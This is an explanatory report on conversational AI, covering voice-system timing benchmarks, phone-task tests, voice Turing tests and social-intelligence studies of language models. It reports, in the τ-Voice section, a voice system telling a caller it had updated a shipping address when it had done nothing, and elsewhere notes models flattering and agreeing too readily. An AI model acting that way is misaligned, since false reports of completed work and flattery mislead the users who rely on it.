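*Beyond Recall* proposes a different way of personalising assistants, so its criticism of LongMemEval may not be impartial, but its main objection is sound. Every answer in the benchmark is a fact that somebody stated outright in an earlier chat. Knowing a person also means being able to predict what they would say about something new, and a system can lead on LongMemEval while scoring close to the minimum on a test of such predictions.

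Adding a memory doesn't fix the earlier failures either. In Liu and colleagues' piecemeal test, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6% on its own, 56.5% with a store of facts and 54.7% with a running summary. The conversations were short enough for the model to process in full, so forgetting wasn't the problem. Rewriting the user's scattered messages as one complete request, with the help of a few worked examples, raised the score to 73.9%.

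Saved memory can even make an early guess last longer. If the software saves "Marta is planning a trip to Lisbon" after that first reply, next month's chat may open with a question about how she liked the trip. A friend who had been in the conversation would know that Marta never agreed to Lisbon, but the stored sentence doesn't record that.

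## Can machines hold a spoken conversation with human timing and a human voice?

Some voice systems now reply almost as quickly as people, and the newest can listen while they talk, but they still often speak at the wrong moment. Their voices and manner also fell well short of human in the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, where listeners took even the best one for a person less than a third of the time. Listeners made those judgments in 2025, however, and voice systems changed a great deal in 2026.

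### Three ways to build a voice system

The oldest design is the cascaded voice system, which runs several programs one after another. A silence detector waits for the user to stop talking, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, a text LLM composes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The first version of ChatGPT Voice worked like this, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls that version's replies slow and stilted. Each program adds delay, and the transcript keeps only the words. If Ben drew out "Saturday…" to such a system, the LLM would receive only the word "Saturday", with no sign that he was reluctant.

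He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a typical cascade to compare with newer designs in *InteractionBench*. The cascade waits for half a second of silence before transcribing, and that wait alone is more than twice the average human gap of about 200 ms.

A turn-based audio model, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, replaces the chain with a single network that takes in and produces sound. The network receives the drawn-out word itself, and it answers sooner because it doesn't have to turn speech into text and back. But a separate small program, the turn detector, still decides when the network may start. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that acts too soon cuts the user off, and one that acts too late makes the reply feel sluggish. OpenAI has dropped the turn detector from its newest system.

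A detector that relies on silence to tell when a user has finished will either interrupt some users or respond too slowly. Suppose a user says "Book a table for…", thinks for a second, and adds "Thursday". A detector that waits half a second will interrupt. One that waits 1.5 seconds will let the user finish, but it will also leave that much silence after every completed sentence, and people begin to infer reluctance from a gap of about 0.6 seconds. A human listener can tell from the word "for" that more is coming, so they don't have to rely on the length of the pause.

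A full-duplex model does not use the detector. It receives the user's sound continuously, even while it is talking, and at short, regular intervals it outputs speech, a backchannel or silence. An open model called Audio Interaction shows the process in its simplest form. According to The Decoder's *New open-source voice model listens nonstop*, it cuts the incoming sound into 0.4-second pieces and after each one produces a marker that means either "stay silent" or "respond". Its developers trained it on about 302,000 hours of artificially assembled sound, because existing collections consist of short clips without long stretches in which a listener should mostly keep quiet. With 0.4-second steps, the model can detect the end of a turn up to 0.4 seconds late, even before computing time is added, so a system meant for natural conversation needs shorter steps.

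### Moshi and the first tests of timing

The best-known early open full-duplex model is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Moshi joins a 7-billion-parameter language model to a codec, a program that turns sound into numerical codes and back. It processes the user's speech and its own as parallel streams, so it can take in an interruption while it is speaking. It also generates the text of its speech alongside the sound, and this "inner monologue" makes the speech more fluent.

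Full-Duplex-Bench tests four parts of conversational timing by playing recorded speech to a system and transcribing its response. For one test, Lin and colleagues picked turns from recordings of real conversations in which the speaker paused for between 0.4 and 1 second and then went on. A system fails if it takes over the turn by saying anything longer than a backchannel, a brief acknowledgment such as "uh-huh". A second test measures how often and how soon a system speaks once a turn has ended. In a third, an artificial user interrupts with a new request, and GPT-4o grades the system's answer from 0 to 5.

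| System | Took over during a pause | Replied at the end of a turn | Average delay of that reply | Answer after an interruption (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s | 0.8 |
| dGSLM | 94% | 98% | 0.35 s | 0.2 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48% | 34% | 0.95 s | 3.6 |
| Gemini Live | 31% | 66% | 1.30 s | 3.4 |

Moshi's average delay is within the human range, but Moshi also started talking in nearly every pause. A system that speaks at every pause will always reply quickly when a turn ends, so a short delay alone is poor evidence of human-like timing. Gemini Live, Google's commercial system, was far better at waiting through pauses, but it took more than a second to reply and missed a third of its turns.

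The fourth part is backchannels. Lin and colleagues compared the systems with 118 native English speakers, who had listened to recorded talk and said "hmm" or "yes" whenever it seemed right. On a scale from 0 (a system's backchannels fall exactly where people's do) to 1 (they never coincide), the four systems scored between 0.90 and 1.00.

Being full-duplex didn't guarantee better timing in other tests either. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used more than 100 hours of conversation recorded by actors in Chinese and English. Systems had to respond to real interruptions and ignore everything else, such as an "uh-huh" or a remark to somebody else in the room. Moshi scored 35 out of 100 for responding to interruptions and 23 for ignoring the rest, and finished last overall. Gemini 2.5 scored 80 and 37. The winning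 team scored 79 and 72 with a cascade plus a small component that judges whether an utterance calls for a response.

Timing also gets worse as a call goes on. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI examiner played a caller with a series of goals, such as booking a table, giving a name and then changing a detail. All three systems tested scored lower as the conversation went on. Turn-taking declined slowly, while instruction-following dropped more sharply and rarely recovered fully. With a slower examiner that never interrupted, Moshi's score for keeping track of who or what was being discussed rose from 2.76 to 3.84 out of 5. So part of the difficulty of maintaining common ground in speech is having to do it quickly.

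### GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live, its first full-duplex system for the general public, on 8 July 2026. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. It says "mhmm" while the user talks, and it can stay quiet when the user asks it to. At launch, more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

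GPT-Live also uses separate models for conversation and harder thinking. If Marta asks for a wheelchair-accessible hotel in York for her father, the voice model passes the request to a larger text model (GPT-5.5 at release) and can keep discussing the journey with her during the search. When the result arrives, the voice model works it into the conversation. A single model would be either too small to search well or too slow to keep up with speech.

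Uberti and Malkani explain how OpenAI keeps the voice model and the text model from interfering with each other. Sound travels on a separate path, so a slow search delays only the search result. The system opens a session with the text model as soon as the call begins and loads the conversation into it, which saves time on the first hard question. During a very long call, a second copy of the voice model loads a shortened record of the conversation while the first copy keeps talking, then takes over. The voice model can fill a short wait by talking, but Uberti and Malkani accept that it can't hide a very slow answer.

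OpenAI's own tests show a large gain. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the full-size GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's turn-based model for developers, by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, citing OpenAI. All these results come from OpenAI or a customer it chose to quote.

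In the independent study *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues played the same recorded speech to seven systems, including GPT-Live. They scored, among other things, whether each system replied on time, waited through a pause and handled interruptions. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items when they measured at the listener's end of the connection, but 56% when they removed the network delay of about 1.5 seconds.

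A delay can improve the score because the test requires a reply to start between 50 ms before the user's last word ends and 2.5 seconds after it. If GPT-Live starts a reply too early, 1.5 seconds in transit can move it into that window. The same delay can move a reply that begins during a 1.5-second pause past the end of the pause. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to the model's own timing, although the 50 ms limit is arguably too strict. One benchmark that He and colleagues cite found that people typically start about 150 ms before the other person's turn ends, so an average human speaker would fail it too.

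The cascade in *InteractionBench* scored highest on spoken tasks such as solving a logic puzzle or counting down, with 38 out of 50, but second-worst on timing. Among the six full-duplex systems, those with better timing mostly did better on the tasks as well. To test common ground, He and colleagues also held conversations of 22 to 24 turns and asked about things the user had or hadn't established, such as which shop to go to when nobody had mentioned one. The commercial systems answered 67% to 88% of these questions consistently with the conversation, and the open full-duplex models only 14% to 35%.

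### Completing a task over the phone

A voice system can have good timing and still fail to help a caller return a pair of shoes. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested both skills together. A simulated caller, with a synthetic voice and one of several accents, phones a shop, an airline or a telephone company about one of 278 problems. The voice system has to check who is calling, follow the company's rules and update the company's records. It passes only if the records end up correct and it has told the caller what it needed to.

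GPT-5, a text model that could reason at length before each reply, solved 85% of the same problems in writing. The best voice system solved 51% in clear audio with an American accent, and 38% when the researchers added background noise, a range of accents and interruptions.

| Provider of the voice system | Solved, clear audio | Solved, realistic audio | Average reaction time | Interruptions per 100 user turns | Sounds correctly ignored |
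|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 1.14 s | 21 | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 0.90 s | 14 | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 1.15 s | 84 | 57% |

In the realistic calls (the last three columns), each system had a different timing problem. OpenAI's was the quickest and interrupted least, but it reacted to almost every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to someone else, such as "hold on". xAI's ignored more of these sounds but interrupted the caller on most turns. Google's ignored about as many as xAI's and interrupted far less, but it often failed to respond when it should have. Reaction time, the average of the delay before replying and the delay before stopping when interrupted, was well above 600 ms for all three.

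Ray and colleagues then went through 91 failed calls by hand and found that the voice system, not the simulated caller, had caused 77 of the failures. The most common causes were faulty reasoning and mishearing. Many calls never got past checking the caller's identity because the system couldn't take down a name or an email address, even when the caller spelled it out. In one call, the system told the customer it had updated a shipping address when it had done nothing.

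The comparison with text suggests that one reason voice systems lag is that they have to answer quickly, which better speech recognition wouldn't fix. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before replying, solved 54% of the problems, only three points more than the best voice system did in clear audio. The voice systems were still far behind a text model that could take time to reason, which a person on the phone can't do.

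*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on the English tasks of a public leaderboard kept by Sierra, the company behind *τ-Voice*. The leaderboard may not use the same version of the tasks or the same audio as the March study, but such differences would not easily explain a rise from 51% to 84.7% in about seven months. The new score also nearly matches GPT-5's score in text, although the best text models had improved since then.

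### How much of the gain comes from the background model?

Most of the improvement in solving problems probably comes from the text model behind GPT-Live-1. At launch, OpenAI published results on its own version of the telephone-company tasks at several levels of background reasoning. According to The Decoder, Advanced Voice Mode solved about 30% of the tasks, while GPT-Live-1 solved about 37% when the background model answered instantly and about 65% when it reasoned at length. Both GPT-Live-1 results used the same voice model, so at least 28 of the 35 points gained came from the background model's extra reasoning.

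The voice model doesn't account for all of the remaining seven points either, since even the instant setting passes hard questions to GPT-5.5 Instant. Tests that have little to do with conversation show the same pattern. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the score rose from 45.3% with Advanced Voice Mode to 84.2% with GPT-Live-1 at the highest reasoning setting. On BrowseComp, which tests web search, it rose from 0.7% to 75.2%.

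The extra thinking makes calls longer. Telephone-company calls averaged about 385 seconds at the high setting and about 225 at the instant setting. The delay is acceptable for a caller with a billing problem, who would otherwise wait in a queue, but few questions in a chat with a friend justify a minute of thinking.

Voice systems can now leave the harder reasoning to a connected text model, so their task success over the phone should rise with each new text model that developers connect. In September, OpenAI paired GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra at a medium reasoning setting and took first place on τ³, the successor to these tests. Timing doesn't benefit in the same way, because it depends on the small model that runs continuously.

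Voice systems without such a partner were doing less well in the summer. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, not including GPT-Live, in 3,825 conversations about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and pedestrian navigation. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast had the highest pass rate, at 49%, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a pass rate of 43%. The tasks differ from those in *τ-Voice*, so these scores can't be used to measure the trend since March.

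Timing matters in the walking task because the walker keeps moving during the call. "Turn left at the next corner" can be right when the system begins the sentence and wrong by the time it finishes. The system has a complete map and the walker's approximate position, but it doesn't know which way the walker is facing. Bhosale and colleagues also point out that a system that never does anything would score very well on ignoring irrelevant sounds and reasonably well on turn-taking. High marks on these measures are therefore meaningful only for a system that also completes its tasks.

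### When the caller changes the request

People often change their minds during a call. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (November 2026), He, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested how five commercial systems handle this. In the main test, a simulated user makes five requests at once, and the answers become available 5 to 60 seconds later. While the system is working, the user asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. Each kind of change occurs in 20 scenarios. A system succeeds if it reports every result the user still wants.

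In a separate test, the user interrupts the system while it reads out a list of five items, to request a pause or ask a question. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each system reported all the results after a change, and the share of items it left out after an interruption.

| System | All results, one moved first | All results, one withdrawn | All results, one added | Items left out after an interruption | Time to stop when interrupted |
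|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live 1.0 | 85% | 90% | 55% | 3.5% | 2.53 s |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 34.5% | 1.15 s |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | 75% | 85% | 65% | 79% | 1.07 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 60% | 65% | 50% | 23% | 1.69 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 40% | 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 2.38 s |

No system reported everything in more than 55% of cases. That figure appears to be the share of scenarios in which the top system, GPT-Realtime 1.5, got all three versions right. It can't be an average of the three, because the system scored between 75% and 80% on each kind of change. For a single change of mind, the best systems fail closer to one time in five, which would still annoy most callers.

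GPT-Live was by far the best at picking up where it had left off. To do that, a system has to track how much the user has heard, which can be less than it has sent because some audio may not have played yet. A system that treats everything it has sent as heard will skip whatever the interruption cut off. When the user interrupted with a question, every system answered it, but on average they went back to the unfinished list only 49% of the time, compared with 74% after a request to pause. A request to pause is a clear sign that the user wants the rest, whereas after a question the system has to remember that the list is unfinished.

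When the user withdrew a request, GPT-Live dropped it in only 40% of cases and otherwise read out the unwanted result. It also took two and a half seconds to stop talking when interrupted. Part of that may be network delay, since He and colleagues had to run GPT-Live in real time but could pause the clock for the other systems. Even the fastest system took more than a second to stop, whereas most overlaps between people last about a tenth of a second.

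The two GPT-Realtime models are a reason not to expect steady improvement. Version 2 came out in May 2026, less than three months after version 1.5. It was better at starting several jobs at once and at choosing the right action first time, but it put the urgent result first in only 10% of cases, down from 95%, and left out more than twice as many items after interruptions. Conversational timing has many parts, and improving one part of a voice system can easily make another worse.

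### Can listeners tell the voice is a machine's?

Besides words, a voice also carries paralinguistic features such as rhythm, stress, pitch, breath and hesitation. In *Human or Machine?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems. They invited 28 people from ten countries and regions to a recording studio to talk with nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations were in English or Chinese, covered everyday topics and typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

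By default, the systems tended to mention that they were AI assistants. So the researchers had the speaker open with an opinion, or gave the system a role, such as a mother discussing exam results with her child, and told it not to reveal its identity. They threw out conversations where it did so anyway. For comparison, they used recordings of two people talking and scripted conversations read by speech synthesisers.

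Then 397 people listened to the recordings in an online game and said whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. In the 2,968 judgments they had made by mid-September 2025, they identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They mistook the nine systems for humans between 7% and 31% of the time.

As in other tests with one partner at a time, the machines should be compared with the human rate, not with 50%. By the rough conversion used for the typed tests, the best of these systems would win about 13% to 24% of direct comparisons with a real person, depending on the language. The top of that range is about ELIZA's win rate in the typed rounds. The comparison is loose because listeners here couldn't ask questions, which should have made the machines harder to detect, as it did when people only read typed conversations.

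When preparing the recordings, Li and colleagues largely removed timing from the test. They evened out the pauses between speakers so that network delays wouldn't reveal a machine. They also discarded many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt or cope with being interrupted. Both steps probably helped the machines. The systems' low success rates therefore reflect how they sounded and what they said, and a live test in 2025 would probably have exposed them even sooner.

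Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. Gender and education made little difference. But in the typed experiments, frequent chatbot users were no better than others at spotting a machine, so people may be learning to recognize synthetic voices faster than chatbot writing.

### What sounded wrong

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had people rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, and experts checked the ratings. The qualities covered habits of meaning and wording, emotion, how mechanical the speaker's persona seemed, and paralinguistic features, both those the body produces, such as breathing, and those it doesn't.

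The systems came close to people in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said a few turns earlier, and they pronounced words well. But their rhythm and pitch were too regular, and they stressed important words too weakly or stressed the wrong ones. They rarely said "um", hedged with "probably" or breathed audibly. Their voices scored even lower on emotion than their words did.

The systems also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, and their sentences sounded written. When a speaker mentioned a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might reply, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" Listeners would notice this even if a system had a perfect voice.

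Listeners took the scripts read by synthetic voices for human in about 36% of judgments, a higher rate than most of the nine systems achieved, although both used artificial voices. Many of the scripts came from real conversations, so much of the gap between them and those systems must come from the way a live system talks. But the scripts were still much less convincing than people, so the sound of the voice matters too.

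The ratings don't prove that any one quality caused the verdicts, because a listener who has already decided that a voice belongs to a machine may go on to describe its rhythm as mechanical. Li and colleagues have some further evidence that the ratings capture something real. They trained an audio model to predict the 18 ratings and fed its predictions into a simple classifier, which labelled 96% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 73% for human listeners. The classifier also did well on recordings from other collections, including noisy telephone calls between people.

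AI models without this training were poor judges, as they are in typed conversations. Nine of them averaged 45% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o's audio version labelled nearly everything human.

### Newer voices

Synthetic speech is now much harder to recognise in short clips than in whole conversations. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with human voices and some with synthetic ones, and their average accuracy in telling them apart was below chance. Listeners relied on hesitations, pauses and expressive changes of tone, which current synthesisers can imitate, and they often mistook the human recordings for synthetic ones. Developers can therefore supply the "um" that was missing from the systems of 2025, but a speech-to-speech system still has to put it where a person would while composing its answer.

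Live calls give mixed results. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people had video calls with AI agents and were told only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. One person who noticed within 10 to 30 seconds said the voice made it "really obvious". Others took longer and mentioned that the agent kept repeating their own phrasing. Some never noticed, and one of them thought a few early glitches had been a distraction. People who have just learned that they were talking to an AI may misremember how soon they suspected it. But they had no reason to be suspicious beforehand, so their experience is closer to ordinary life than a Turing test is.

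No published Turing test appears to have included GPT-Live or a similar commercial full-duplex system by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from developers comparing their systems with other machines. Nvidia rated its full-duplex model PersonaPlex, which is based on Moshi's design, at 3.90 for conversational naturalness, against 3.72 for Gemini Live and 3.11 for Moshi, according to NDTV's *All about NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, An AI Tool That Talks Like A Friend*. These figures show improvement, but without a score for real people on the same scale, they don't show how close the systems are to human conversation.

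One small result from *InteractionBench* suggests that systems still have patchy control of their voices. He, Xu and colleagues asked each system to whisper and checked the sound of its replies, since a system can say in a normal voice that it is whispering. Only Gemini Live whispered on most requests, eight out of ten. People whisper easily, and do so without being asked when someone nearby is asleep.

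## Do language models have the social skills that conversation uses?

Language models now answer written questions about social situations about as well as people do, and better on some tests. They do less well when they have to act in such situations, for instance by negotiating, staying quiet or giving a user unwelcome advice. Their clearest difference from people is that they agree too readily.

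Researchers have mostly measured how models answer questions. In *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) divide social intelligence into six abilities: perceiving social signals, knowing facts and norms, remembering people, reasoning about situations, imagining how things might look otherwise, and interacting. They reviewed decades of work and concluded that most of the progress had come on fixed datasets, artificial scenes and laboratory encounters. Interaction, which conversation tests most directly, is the hardest ability to study in these settings.

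### False beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label. To pass, the child must say that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn.

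GPT-3.5 passed this test. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) reports that it gave a 100% probability that the bag held popcorn and a 99% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that the label should no longer mislead Sam. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Adding a space before one sentence switched one of the model's answers from popcorn to chocolate.

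Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred multiplication problems like 3 × 7 right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, and nobody would say that it had learned to multiply with 99% accuracy.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with people on a wider range of tests, with new questions added so that models couldn't rely on published ones. People and models made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief task. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in short stories say things that aren't literally true.

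GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time. GPT-4 could infer what Lisa knew but avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2-70B appeared to beat people on faux pas, probably because it tended to answer that characters didn't know, which was always correct in these stories.

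Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 people on stories with changes like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the changed versions. This weakens the claim that the changes are trivial for anyone with a theory of mind, though people may have failed because they skimmed a story they thought they recognised.

### How newer models do

Models that reason before answering handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles, in case the models had been trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, with Claude's reasoning both on and off. On five of the seven kinds of change, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it.

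Almost every model failed on the two remaining changes. In one, somebody moves an object between transparent containers while its owner is out. In the other, the object sits on top of things rather than inside them. In both, the owner will see where the object is when they return to the room. Claude called one of these stories "a classic false belief task" and predicted that the owner would look in the old place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve such stories by picturing the room. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found a similar problem in earlier models, which often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. If so, part of the models' difficulty is with common sense about seeing, not with reasoning about minds. There were only two stories for each change, so the scores are rough.

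De Haan and colleagues also reproduce benchmark results that show the opposite mistake. On reworded stories about moved objects, versions of OpenAI's o1 answered 96% to 100% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36% to 49% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief questions. A conversation partner that made o1's mistake would keep explaining things that people already know.

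Some evidence suggests that models do more than match the plot of a famous story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. This shows that the networks contain the information, but not that they use it when replying. Overall, the survey concludes that leading models match people on many of these tests, but their scores still drop when the format changes slightly.

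### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists use on people. One question asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves his workplace. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The gap was 18 points on the two tests of understanding emotions and 26 to 30 points on the three tests of managing them.

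The human figures come from 112 to 200 people per test, many of them students. The tests were already public, so the training data may have included some of the questions. But memorization is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT-4 could write new tests of the same kind. When 467 people took both the old and new versions, they found them equally hard on average.

A more serious problem is that one of the tests asks people what they would do rather than what they think is best. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job is in tears, and the person taking the test has a meeting in ten minutes. Someone who admits they would go to the meeting may lose the mark, but a model doesn't face that conflict. Schlegel and colleagues point out that people often behave less well than they know how to, because of tiredness, mood or competing demands, and they regard the models' consistency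 as an advantage. Consistency may be an advantage in a customer-service chat, but the test measures only the ability to choose the kindest of five options, which is easier than finding something kind to say.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In conversation, a correct guess about the other person is useful only if it changes what one does next. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do or think, but not "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to a particular partner. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts well will act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues show that they can't assume this of language models.

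In the simplest example, a model plays a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, the model should play paper every time. The researchers counted a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and measured how far each model fell short of perfect play per round. Random play falls short by 1.0. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time, yet fell short by 0.86, only slightly better than random play. A simple program that counted past moves fell short by 0.08.

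Giving the models more help didn't close the gap. Llama 3 70B still fell short by 0.24 when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move, though it did better with a reminder to maximise its score. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 did much better against the repetitive opponent, falling short by only 0.07, but it predicted only 64% of the moves. Against an opponent that responded to its moves, it fell short by 0.91. So accurate prediction and good play don't always go together.

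These were small open models, and today's best systems would surely beat an opponent that always plays rock. But the separation between predicting and acting also appears in conversations. *Social World Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 was much better than Llama 4 Maverick at reaching its goals in role-played encounters, scoring 6.04 out of 10 against 4.52. The two models were almost equally useful when they gave another player predictions about the encounter.

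### Role-played encounters with private goals

Those encounters come from *SOTOPIA*, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test social skill in action. Two players each receive a private goal and a character with a personality and secrets. They share a situation, such as a man selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio. The buyer might want the chair for $80 while the seller wants at least $90. The players take turns speaking, gesturing, acting or doing nothing for up to 20 turns, and either may leave.

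Afterwards a judge, usually another language model, scores each player on seven things. It gives 0 to 10 each for achieving the goal, seeming believable and learning something new, −5 to 5 each for the effects on the relationship and on the player's finances, and −10 to 0 each for giving away secrets and breaking social rules. GPT-4's goal scores correlated with human judges' scores at 0.71 when models played and 0.78 when people did, but the match was much weaker on several other dimensions, so the goal score is the most trustworthy.

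Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4. People scored higher than GPT-4 on achieving their goals, whether they faced GPT-4 or each other. The choice of tasks favoured the people, but the transcripts also show differences that the tasks weren't chosen for. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and the people used 16.8. GPT-4 usually repeated the other player's point before answering, while people just answered. When told to buy something for $454, it sometimes opened with that offer, so the price could only rise, whereas a person opened at $400. When two players disagreed about music, GPT-4 proposed a compromise, while people tended to insist on their own choice.

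Later studies report higher scores, but on a different selection of tasks. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes a hard set of 70 tasks. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) gives results on the hard set for several well-known models, and *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer models.

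| Study | Player | Partner | Goal score on hard tasks (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 6.15 |
| 2023 | People | GPT-4 | 5.95 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 4.85 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.97 |
| 2025 | o1 | GPT-4o | 6.65 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | 6.20 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash, with reasoning | Another model | 8.19 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with reasoning | Another model | 8.09 |

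The table doesn't show that models have overtaken people, because the people tested in 2023 played other people or GPT-4 on 20 tasks, while the later models played other models on a larger set. A model can also seem skilful because its opponent gives way easily. The 2025 scores show that reasoning models were no better at these encounters than GPT-4o, although they were far ahead of it in mathematics and programming. Scores had probably risen by 2026, but no one can say how the increase compares with human performance.

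*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) compares models with people over a long series of encounters between the same characters. All the models became less believable and less successful as the series went on. Better memory helped, but when success depended on what had happened in earlier encounters, the best models still reached their goals significantly less often than people.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that the format of the conversation changes how hard a model bargains. Chat software normally gives the model the other player's words as messages from a user. The team gave them as the results of a tool call, the way a model receives search results, and kept the model's earlier reasoning available. Goal scores rose from 8.19 to 8.66 for Qwen and from 8.09 to 8.41 for DeepSeek. In one scene, where the player hoped to buy something for about $14, the two models opened below that price in 10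 of 30 games, compared with 2 of 30 in the ordinary format with reasoning. All ten games ended in a purchase, for $14.50 to $16. Keeping the earlier reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, since Qwen did worse when it had that reasoning in an ordinary chat. Models may have learned to please whoever sends a user's message, but the team did not test that explanation.

### Knowing when to say nothing

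In a group conversation, each person has to keep deciding whether to join in, which a model in an ordinary text chat never has to do. Mathur and colleagues note that adding even one person to a pair creates new kinds of coordination and conflict.

In *Time to Talk* (2025), Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky tested how a language model decides when to speak. They used online games of Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to a criminal gang and the rest try to identify them by talking and voting. Anyone could type at any time. The researchers repeatedly prompted the model to decide whether to send a message and, when it chose to, prompted it again to write the message. The model did about as well as the human players and blended in with them. Its decisions about when to speak resembled theirs, though the content of its messages differed.

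This is good evidence that a language model can choose when to speak in a typed group chat. But the researchers helped it considerably by adjusting the first prompt according to how much the model had already said. Everyone in the game also has the same topic and an obvious reason to talk. A dinner guest has to notice that two others are about to quarrel, or that a third hasn't spoken for ten minutes, and then decide whether a joke would help. Voice systems are further behind. Several tested in 2026 still answered remarks meant for someone else in the room.

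### Empathy

People often rate a model's replies as more caring than a person's. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 195 patient questions from an online forum that doctors had already answered. Health professionals who didn't know the source rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote 52 words on average, while the chatbot wrote 211, so the difference reflects having time as much as empathy.

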